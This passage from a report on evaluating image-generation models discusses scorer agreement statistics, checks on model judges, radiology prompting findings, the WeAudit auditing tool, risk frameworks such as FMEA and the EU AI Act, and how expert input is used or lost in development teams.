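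The second measure, quadratic weighted kappa, looks at the size of the disagreements. It squares the difference between two ratings, so a gap of one point counts as 1, a gap of two points as 4 and a gap of four points as 16. It then compares the total with what chance would produce if each rater used each score just as often:

Quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

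On the same scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the Community Scorers reached 0.24 for blind people in Kenya, 0.46 for people of short stature in Kenya and 0.44 for little people in the US.

The lead for blind people, who set the standard, rated some images again six months later. The kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, which is only moderate agreement. The scorer's kappa of 0.24 is still far lower. Nobody repeated the ratings in the other two communities.

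Some of the changes between rounds were corrections, with the lead lowering several scores after noticing faults they had missed the first time, such as a blindfold or the wrong use of a cane. A scorer trained on the first round would have learned from those mistaken scores. It would be worth having the lead recheck a sample of early ratings before training begins.

All the results also depend on one person's judgment in each community. The scorer had a mandate from the organisation, but the study doesn't show how closely other members would agree with the scores.

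### Using a scorer as a filter

A scorer may be useful even if it often gets the exact rating wrong. The researchers tested whether the Community Scorers could filter out poor images before anyone saw them. They kept only images with a predicted score of 4 or 5, then checked the results against the leads' ratings:

| Images | Kept by untrained Phi-4 | Kept by the Community Scorers |
|---|---|---|
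| Bad (rated 1 or 2 by the lead) | 95–100% | 20–50% |
| Good (rated 4 or 5 by the lead) | 95–100% | 69–90% |

Untrained Phi-4 let almost every image through. The Community Scorers removed at least half of the bad images in each of the three communities, but they also removed 10% to 31% of the good ones, depending on the community.

Whether that is good enough depends on the use. If half the images in a batch were good, 18% of those that passed the filter would be bad with the best figures in both ranges, and 42% with the worst. An editor who picks one picture from twenty would save time with either filter, but a website that publishes pictures automatically could not rely on either.

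The scorers can't replace a safety filter either, since they had no examples of the most offensive images to learn from.

Another disadvantage of a trained scorer is that it gives developers a number without a reason, so they can't tell from a low score whether the cane, the classroom or the person's expression was at fault. A rubric gives reasons, but a model judge applying it may get them wrong. It makes sense to use a scorer to sort large numbers of images and a rubric to work out what to fix.

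### Checks before trusting a stand-in

First, two people should apply the criteria to the same images. If they often disagree, the criteria need rewording before anyone tests a model judge. Their level of agreement also shows how much to expect from the judge. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) reports that its three domain experts agreed 98.3% of the time, while its two model judges agreed with the experts 95.3% and 94.7% of the time. But its standard included only cases on which all three experts had agreed, which probably left out the hardest ones.

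The judge should score images that played no part in writing the rubric or training the scorer. The set needs plenty of both acceptable and unacceptable images. With 60 of each, a sensitivity or specificity of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the image model rarely gets an object right, the researchers may have to generate hundreds of pictures to find 60 good ones. Real photographs can supply some of the acceptable images, but they may be easier to judge than generated ones.

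The developer should calculate the two error rates for each criterion as well as for the final verdict. If a judge almost never catches a fault, the developer can reword the criterion, show the judge a reference picture or have people score that criterion instead. Splitting a criterion may also help, for example by replacing "Is the braille valid?" with narrower questions such as "How many columns of dots does each cell have?"

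Researchers should also change things that ought to make no difference:

- **The run.** The same judge should give similar scores if it sees the same images again.
- **The examples.** If the instructions include sample verdicts, they should contain as many rejections as acceptances. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples skewed towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy of one set of answers by 26.8 percentage points, although the answers were the same. Examples skewed towards "no" did not have the opposite effect. The judge was marking answers to questions about videos, so the size of the effect may differ for images.
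- **The judge.** *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 and got the same top three image models, but three others changed places. Small differences in rank therefore deserve little trust. Two judges can also agree because they have the same blind spot, so a second judge is no substitute for a person.

A judge that passes these checks may still be safer to use for average scores than for scores on single images. *GenPuzzle* (2026) reaches this conclusion about its own judge, which flags images with uncertain scores for human review. Experts should also see a random sample of the images the judge scored with high confidence, since GPT-4o's confidence would probably have been just as high for the missing drum straps.

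### When to go back to the experts

An automatic judge can become less accurate over time, even if nobody changes it. GenEval is a popular test of whether image models draw the right objects, colours and positions. *GenEval 2* reports that GenEval's automatic scores matched human judgment well at release but now differ greatly from it, because the judge is less accurate on images from newer models.

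*EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 images that GenEval's scorer had failed, including some for the prompt "Five cars on the street". GPT-5.5 passed 190 of them, or 84%. It makes mistakes too, so the true share of wrongly failed images may differ, but a developer who trusted GenEval's scorer could have spent months fixing faults that weren't there.

Experts should score a fresh sample whenever the developer releases a new image model or changes the judge, because the judge's error rates may have changed, in which case the old correction no longer applies. Fifty images may be enough to reveal a large change in those rates, though not to measure it precisely.

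A new sample of scores won't reveal a concern that the rubric never covered. To find one, experts need to write prompts again, and it's best to ask them when the images have a new use, when a new group of people will see them, or when nearly every image passes. A rubric for teaching scans is of little use for judging scans for planning surgery, and a model that has learned to draw straight white canes may now draw them in the wrong hand.

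## Using the findings in responsible-AI practice

Responsible-AI practice is how an organisation finds, documents and reduces the harms of its AI systems. A finding from a prompting session leads to a change only if it reaches someone who can act on it. For example, the designer of a scan viewer can't fix a model that leaves contrast dye out of its generated scans, and the people who train the model can't decide how many generated scans a trainee should see. Each finding therefore needs someone responsible for it, an action for them to take, and a retest to check whether the action worked.

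### From the radiology findings to actions

In response to what they heard from radiologists, trainees and students, Morrison and colleagues suggest linking words in the prompt to regions of the scan, marking generated scans in the viewer, and watermarking them. The table includes these suggestions, along with other actions and retests a team might choose.

| What participants found | Who can act | What they could do | How to retest |
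|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast-enhanced scans | The team that chooses the training data | Collect such scans, or declare them out of scope and warn users | A radiologist reads scans from new prompts that need contrast |
| Findings missing or invented | Model developers and viewer designers | Show which words produced which region | Change one finding in the prompt, keep the seed, and check that nothing else changes |
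| Resolution too low | Model developers | Raise it, or publish the smallest finding the model shows reliably | Radiologists look for nodules of several sizes in a mix of real and generated scans |
| "Small" and "mild" used inconsistently | Whoever prepares the training reports | Add measurements to the reports | Request three sizes and measure the results |
| Generated scans that look real | Viewer designers | Label them on screen and watermark the files | Copy a scan onto a slide and see whether a colleague can tell |
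| Learners seeing what they expect to see | Lecturers | Have a radiologist check each scan before class | Test the students on real scans |
| A wait of three to four minutes | Lecturers and engineers | Generate scans in advance | Time a typical request |

Declaring contrast-enhanced scans out of scope takes less work than collecting new scans, but users need to see a warning when their prompt calls for one. A warning triggered only by the word "contrast" would have missed R4 and R9, who never asked for contrast but described conditions they expected to see on a contrast-enhanced scan. The warning should also appear for conditions that doctors normally diagnose with contrast dye, such as a tear in the aorta.

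If the developers collect new scans instead, they need to record which patients received dye, or the model can't learn what the word means. If 30 new prompts then all produce visible contrast, that can show that the main fault has gone, but not that the model is reliable. A model that failed on 3% of prompts would still pass this test about 40% of the time.

### Showing which words produced which region

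R7 asked for a tear in the aorta and could not tell whether the model had drawn one. A viewer that highlighted the region linked to the word "dissection" would at least have shown R7 where to look. Aidan Bradshaw and other members of the radiology team addressed this problem in a short 2025 paper on token-wise attribution for text-to-CT generation, which means tracing parts of a scan back to individual words or parts of words. Morrison and colleagues cite this work as a possible solution but say the task requires a lot of computation and is underexplored. They did not test such highlighting in their sessions.

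One common approach uses cross-attention, the part of many image models that connects text to image. The model divides the image into patches and computes a score for how relevant each word is to each patch. It then turns the scores into weights:

Weight of a word in a patch = exp(score of that word) / sum of exp(score) over all the words

If "right", "pleural" and "effusion" score 1, 1 and 3 in one patch, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so "effusion" has the most influence there. Colouring every patch by its weight for "effusion" gives a map of where the model used that word.

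Cross-attention maps from image generators can be informative. Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) used them in *Generate to Ground* to find the region of a medical image that a phrase describes. The generators did better than the kind of model usually used for this task, without being trained for it.

However, a high weight doesn't prove that a word changed the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions* (2026) describes a more direct check, removing one word at a time and regenerating the image with the same seed. If the fluid around the lung remains after "effusion" is removed from the prompt, the word was not responsible for it.

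Maps are also poor at exposing invented findings. The weights in each patch add up to 1, so a bone tumour nobody requested still gets attributed to words in the prompt. A highlighted region might also worsen confirmation bias, because a student who sees "dissection" highlighted over the aorta has one more reason to believe the tear is there. Morrison and colleagues cite evidence that misleading AI explanations can lead people to reason incorrectly. A useful test would be to show students the maps with some scans that lack the requested finding.

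### What developers need from a report

To find out what makes a report usable, Deng and colleagues interviewed seven people in industry who had already involved users in testing generative AI. They used these interviews and their observations of 11 people testing Stable Diffusion to design WeAudit, a website for auditing image models.

WeAudit organises the work into two connected loops. In the first, people explore prompts, inspect the images, reflect on them in light of their own experience and report what they find. In the second, they discuss and verify the reports, which may suggest new prompts to explore. The website can show images from two prompts side by side and offers examples from earlier audits.

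For the main study, 45 students at a US university audited Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could then discuss their findings online for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared images from different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until seeing them next to the pictures for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The study had no comparison group using a plainer website, so it can't show how many of these problems the students would have found anyway.

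Students who viewed more of the examples from earlier audits filed more reports per prompt, but their reports were often variations on those examples. Race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags that students used for affected groups.

Deng and colleagues then showed the reports to ten practitioners, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews. The practitioners wanted to know what the reporter had seen, why it was harmful and to whom. They gave more weight to reports about the reporter's own identity or community, and some asked for a rating of severity. The report form included a question about what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. Practitioners would not necessarily follow the reporter's suggestion, but it helped them understand the complaint.

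R3's complaint about contrast might read like this in the same format:

- **What I saw:** I asked for necrotizing pneumonia with contrast, and the blood vessels are no brighter than the tissue around them.
- **Why it matters, and to whom:** Students would not learn how dye reveals dead tissue.
- **How serious it is:** I could still use the scan to show the disease, but not to teach contrast.
- **What a fixed scan would show:** Bright vessels, with the dead tissue staying dark.

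Developers who receive many reports also need a way to decide which to trust. Deng and colleagues asked 84 crowdworkers whether they could understand why each reporter had found the images harmful, and on average about 80% said yes. But for a few reports, everyone on the research team understood the harm and most of the crowdworkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups that few of the crowdworkers belonged to. A majority vote would also fail for reports that depend on specialist knowledge. Most crowdworkers would see nothing wrong with R3's scan, for example, so another radiologist should verify that report.

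### Deciding what to fix first

Several practitioners in the WeAudit study said they would prioritise problems that surprised other users, partly because those might attract attention on social media. Deng and colleagues object that this protects the company's reputation more than the people affected. This approach also favours errors that are easy to see, but the most harmful errors in a teaching scan may be ones students overlook.

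In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied two methods from safety engineering to image models that artists use. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and then examined how teams prepare the training data, combine the model with other models in a product, and offer it to artists.

One method, failure mode and effects analysis, lists the ways in which each step could go wrong and gives each a risk priority number. In standard practice, this number is the product of three scores from 1 to 10:

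Risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

With invented scores, two faults in a teaching scan might compare like this:

| Fault | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing contrast, seen by a radiologist | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| An extra disease, seen by a radiologist | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| An extra disease, seen by a student | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |

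The extra disease ranks second if only radiologists use the scans and first if students do. The scores depend on judgment, though, and multiplying them can give a rare but disastrous fault a low total. A fault scored 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection gets only 30, so a team should review the most severe faults whatever their total.

The other method, system theoretic process analysis, covers how the parts of a system and the people around it affect each other. It produces a list of unsafe actions with a safety requirement for each, such as "the viewer must not display a generated scan without a label". Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours per stage, which most teams can spare. But the researchers did the analysis themselves as an illustration, so it does not show what a product team would have done with the results.

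### Tying a test to a use and its level of risk

How much a fault matters can depend on how people use the images. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording this on THUMB cards ("Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias"). Each card describes where people will use the images, how bias might appear (with an example), the harms it might cause and how to test for them.

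The cards follow the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans some uses of AI, and Luna and colleagues wrote a card for each of the three levels below that:

| Risk level | Use on the card | How bias might appear | Recommended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Police sketches of suspects | "A person" who robbed someone is drawn as a man by default | All three kinds of measure, with checks across seeds and wordings |
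| Limited | Pictures for media and health campaigns | A request for a woman doctor produces a less faithful picture than one for a man | Counts first, then measures of stereotyping and of unequal treatment |
| Minimal | Pictures for classrooms and games | Nurses are women and doctors are men | Simple counts, with more if the use changes |

The three kinds of measure come from a catalogue of published methods. The first counts how often software labels the people in the pictures as men or women. The second compares numerical representations of the images, which can reveal associations that a count would miss. The third measures the effects of using the pictures, such as whether a safety filter flags women more often than men.

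If a model generates men by default, counting the men and women in its images would show this in all three settings. The default could reinforce a stereotype in a classroom, while in a police investigation it could point officers towards the wrong suspect. The developer has to state in the model card which of these uses the test was for.

Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the cards in a real audit from start to finish. The cards also draw on measures that researchers have already published, and no such measure may exist for a concern that an expert raises for the first time. The format can accommodate other subjects, however. A card for the missing contrast might contain this:

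| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | A lecturer shows generated chest scans to trainees |
| How the fault appears | The prompt asks for a tear in the aorta with contrast, and the scan shows no dye |
| Example | The generated scan beside a real one |
| Possible harm | Trainees learn to judge the aorta without the sign that doctors rely on |
| Test | Thirty prompts that need contrast, read by two radiologists |

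This describes the test but not how the team responded, so the team would need to add who owns the problem, what they decided and when they will test again.

### What laws and standards ask for

Under the EU AI Act, duties depend on what a system is for. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, test the system and keep technical documentation. For limited-risk uses, the main duty is openness, such as telling people that a picture is AI-generated. The Act places few demands on minimal-risk uses. According to Luna and colleagues, providers of general-purpose AI, which includes image models, are also expected to reduce bias and protect fundamental rights.

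The risk of a generated image depends more on its use than on its field. Luna and colleagues treat classroom illustration as minimal risk, although the EU AI Act lists some other uses in education as high-risk. A generated scan shown in a lecture might likewise require much less evidence than the same scan used in a regulated medical product.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In it, NIST treats harmful bias as a central concern and asks organisations to identify, measure and reduce it from design to use. In the 2023 version, NIST also recommends collecting feedback from people outside the development team, and consulting domain experts and affected communities "as necessary".

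Two international standards address similar issues. IEEE 7003, on bias in algorithms, encourages organisations to involve stakeholders and to keep auditing after release. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations that seek certification to set up processes for governing AI and assessing its risks.

Luna and colleagues conclude that these documents call for audits but give only high-level guidance on conducting them. None of the requirements they describe would oblige a developer to let radiologists write their own prompts. A prompting study can supply evidence for a risk assessment, but a developer could probably also satisfy much of this guidance with automatic tests and a few expert reviews.

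### How expert input gets lost inside a team

Even a team that wants expert advice may use less of it as a project goes on. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks while it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team and observed its work for about 71 hours. The project involved text, not images, but a team working on an image model would face many of the same pressures.

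The developers first hoped to record real conversations between lecturers and the university's teaching consultants. They gave this up because recording could have discouraged lecturers from speaking openly. They staged a few conversations instead, but these took too long to clean up. Finally, they built a program that played the part of a lecturer, and 18 experts typed advice to it, producing more than 130 conversations.

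There were too few real conversations to train the chatbot, so the team generated 1,000 artificial ones modelled on them. To save time, nobody checked these directly before training. The experts had supplied the pattern but had not seen most of the chatbot's training data. A team that trained an image model on synthetic scans could end up in the same position.

The experts' influence on the criteria was also limited. The developers wrote a first draft and invited experts to revise it in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each. Some experts found it hard to remember that they were reviewing the criteria and not the chatbot. The experts could see how a model judge had scored some answers, but could not edit a criterion and see how the scores changed, so most of their edits were minor. One expert asked for this kind of live test, and another wanted to see the criteria beforehand.

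The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. The experts found this tedious, so the developers took over, believing they now had a reasonable sense of how an expert would judge. They also adjusted the model judge's instructions until its rankings were closer to those of human raters. Because the developers were now among those raters, their misunderstandings could become part of the standard.

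The developers looked for criteria that distinguished their chatbot from another model, and considered a criterion less important if nearly every answer got a perfect score. That makes sense when comparing models but is risky for safety. If every generated chest scan has the heart on the correct side, the criterion doesn't help rank two models, but checking it would still reveal a serious fault in the next version.

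These were reasonable responses to a shortage of time, and the experts generally valued taking part. The simplest safeguard is to schedule a few times for experts to see the work again. Szymanski and colleagues recommend such reviews, including of synthetic data. In an image project, having experts spend an hour looking at a random sample of training images and ratings could reveal whether the developers' judgment had drifted from theirs.

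Experts also need to know how their contributions will be used, since a radiologist who agrees to find faults in a model has not necessarily agreed to help train it. One consultant worried that giving the program "all my tips and tricks" might help it take their job. Szymanski and colleagues advise stating in the consent form whether contributions will go into training, testing or the finished product.

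### When consultation only lends approval

Critics of consultation argue that it can make a product look acceptable when the developer has already decided on its purpose and release. For example, radiologists might find faults in a model, and the developer might fix the easy ones and announce that radiologists helped test it, without ever asking them whether hospitals should use it at all.

The chatbot study shows how experts' participation can make a tool more credible. One consultant said that knowing the designers would make it easier to recommend the tool to lecturers. The consultants trusted the university and had some influence on the work, so the recommendation might be deserved. But a company could gain the same credibility by consulting experts and ignoring their advice.

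Deng and colleagues accept much of this criticism of their system, WeAudit. It helps users send better reports, but the company still decides whether to act on them. Practitioners told the researchers that the pursuit of profit often hinders action, even when staff sincerely want to help.

One response is to consult experts earlier. By the time R3 asked for contrast, MedSyn's developers had chosen its training data, so fixing the problem meant collecting new scans and training again. A radiologist could have raised it before training with almost no effort. Early advice can also change the whole plan, as when the workshops for *Back to the Communities* led its researchers to abandon a universal test of cultural sensitivity. But experts can't foresee every fault, so they still need to try the finished model.

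Developers could also respond by giving experts a say over which uses are allowed. A developer could agree in advance that radiologists may rule out certain uses, such as consulting generated scans during an emergency. The agreement has to be specific, because a promise to "take views into account" leaves the developer free to do nothing.

Developers can also publish a response to each finding, saying whether they fixed the problem, ruled it out of scope or disagreed with the finding, and why. These responses would fit naturally in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Readers learn little from a statement that "outside experts tested the model" unless the developer also reports what kind of experts they were, when they saw the model, what they asked for and what changed. The experts should be able to check this account before publication.

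Published responses let outsiders count how many findings led to a change, though they don't force a developer to act. They also make it harder to present experts as supporters of a release they opposed.

Deng and colleagues recommend ways to put outside pressure on a company that won't listen. They point to Turkopticon, a website where crowdworkers review the people who hire them, as a model for collective action. They also call for legal protection for outsiders who audit AI systems, so that experts can test a model and publish what they find without the developer's invitation.

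### Have such studies changed a released model?

There is very little published evidence that these findings have changed later models. The radiology study is the best place to look for an effect, because three of its authors later worked on a successor to the model it tested. But *MedSyn2*, the paper on that successor, cites the study only to support the claim that generated scans can help train radiologists. It reports better image quality in several "contrast windows", which are display settings unrelated to contrast dye, and its main text does not discuss contrast-enhanced scans.

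Some of the changes match what participants wanted. In one demonstration, the developers generated a healthy chest, then added fluid around the lungs and then a nodule, while keeping most of the anatomy the same. This is close to R8's idea of showing medical staff what an enlarged heart looks like in someone who might have tuberculosis. The developers suggest using their method to teach trainees about combinations of diseases. However, they do not mention the prompting sessions as a reason for the new controls, so the paper gives no evidence that the sessions influenced them.

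The WeAudit study did not track whether any report led to a fix. The ten practitioners in the study said that the reports would help them reduce harm, but they were imagining how they might use reports about a model outside their own work.

The chatbot study comes closest to showing a change. The developers adjusted the chatbot's training and instructions using scores on criteria that experts had helped write. But the researchers stopped observing before the chatbot went into regular use and did not measure whether the adjustments improved its advice.

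Companies may also act on experts' findings without saying so, and we can't tell how often from the lack of published cases. A convincing case would need a dated finding, a record of the decision it led to, and a retest of the old and new versions of the model by experts who don't know which is which.
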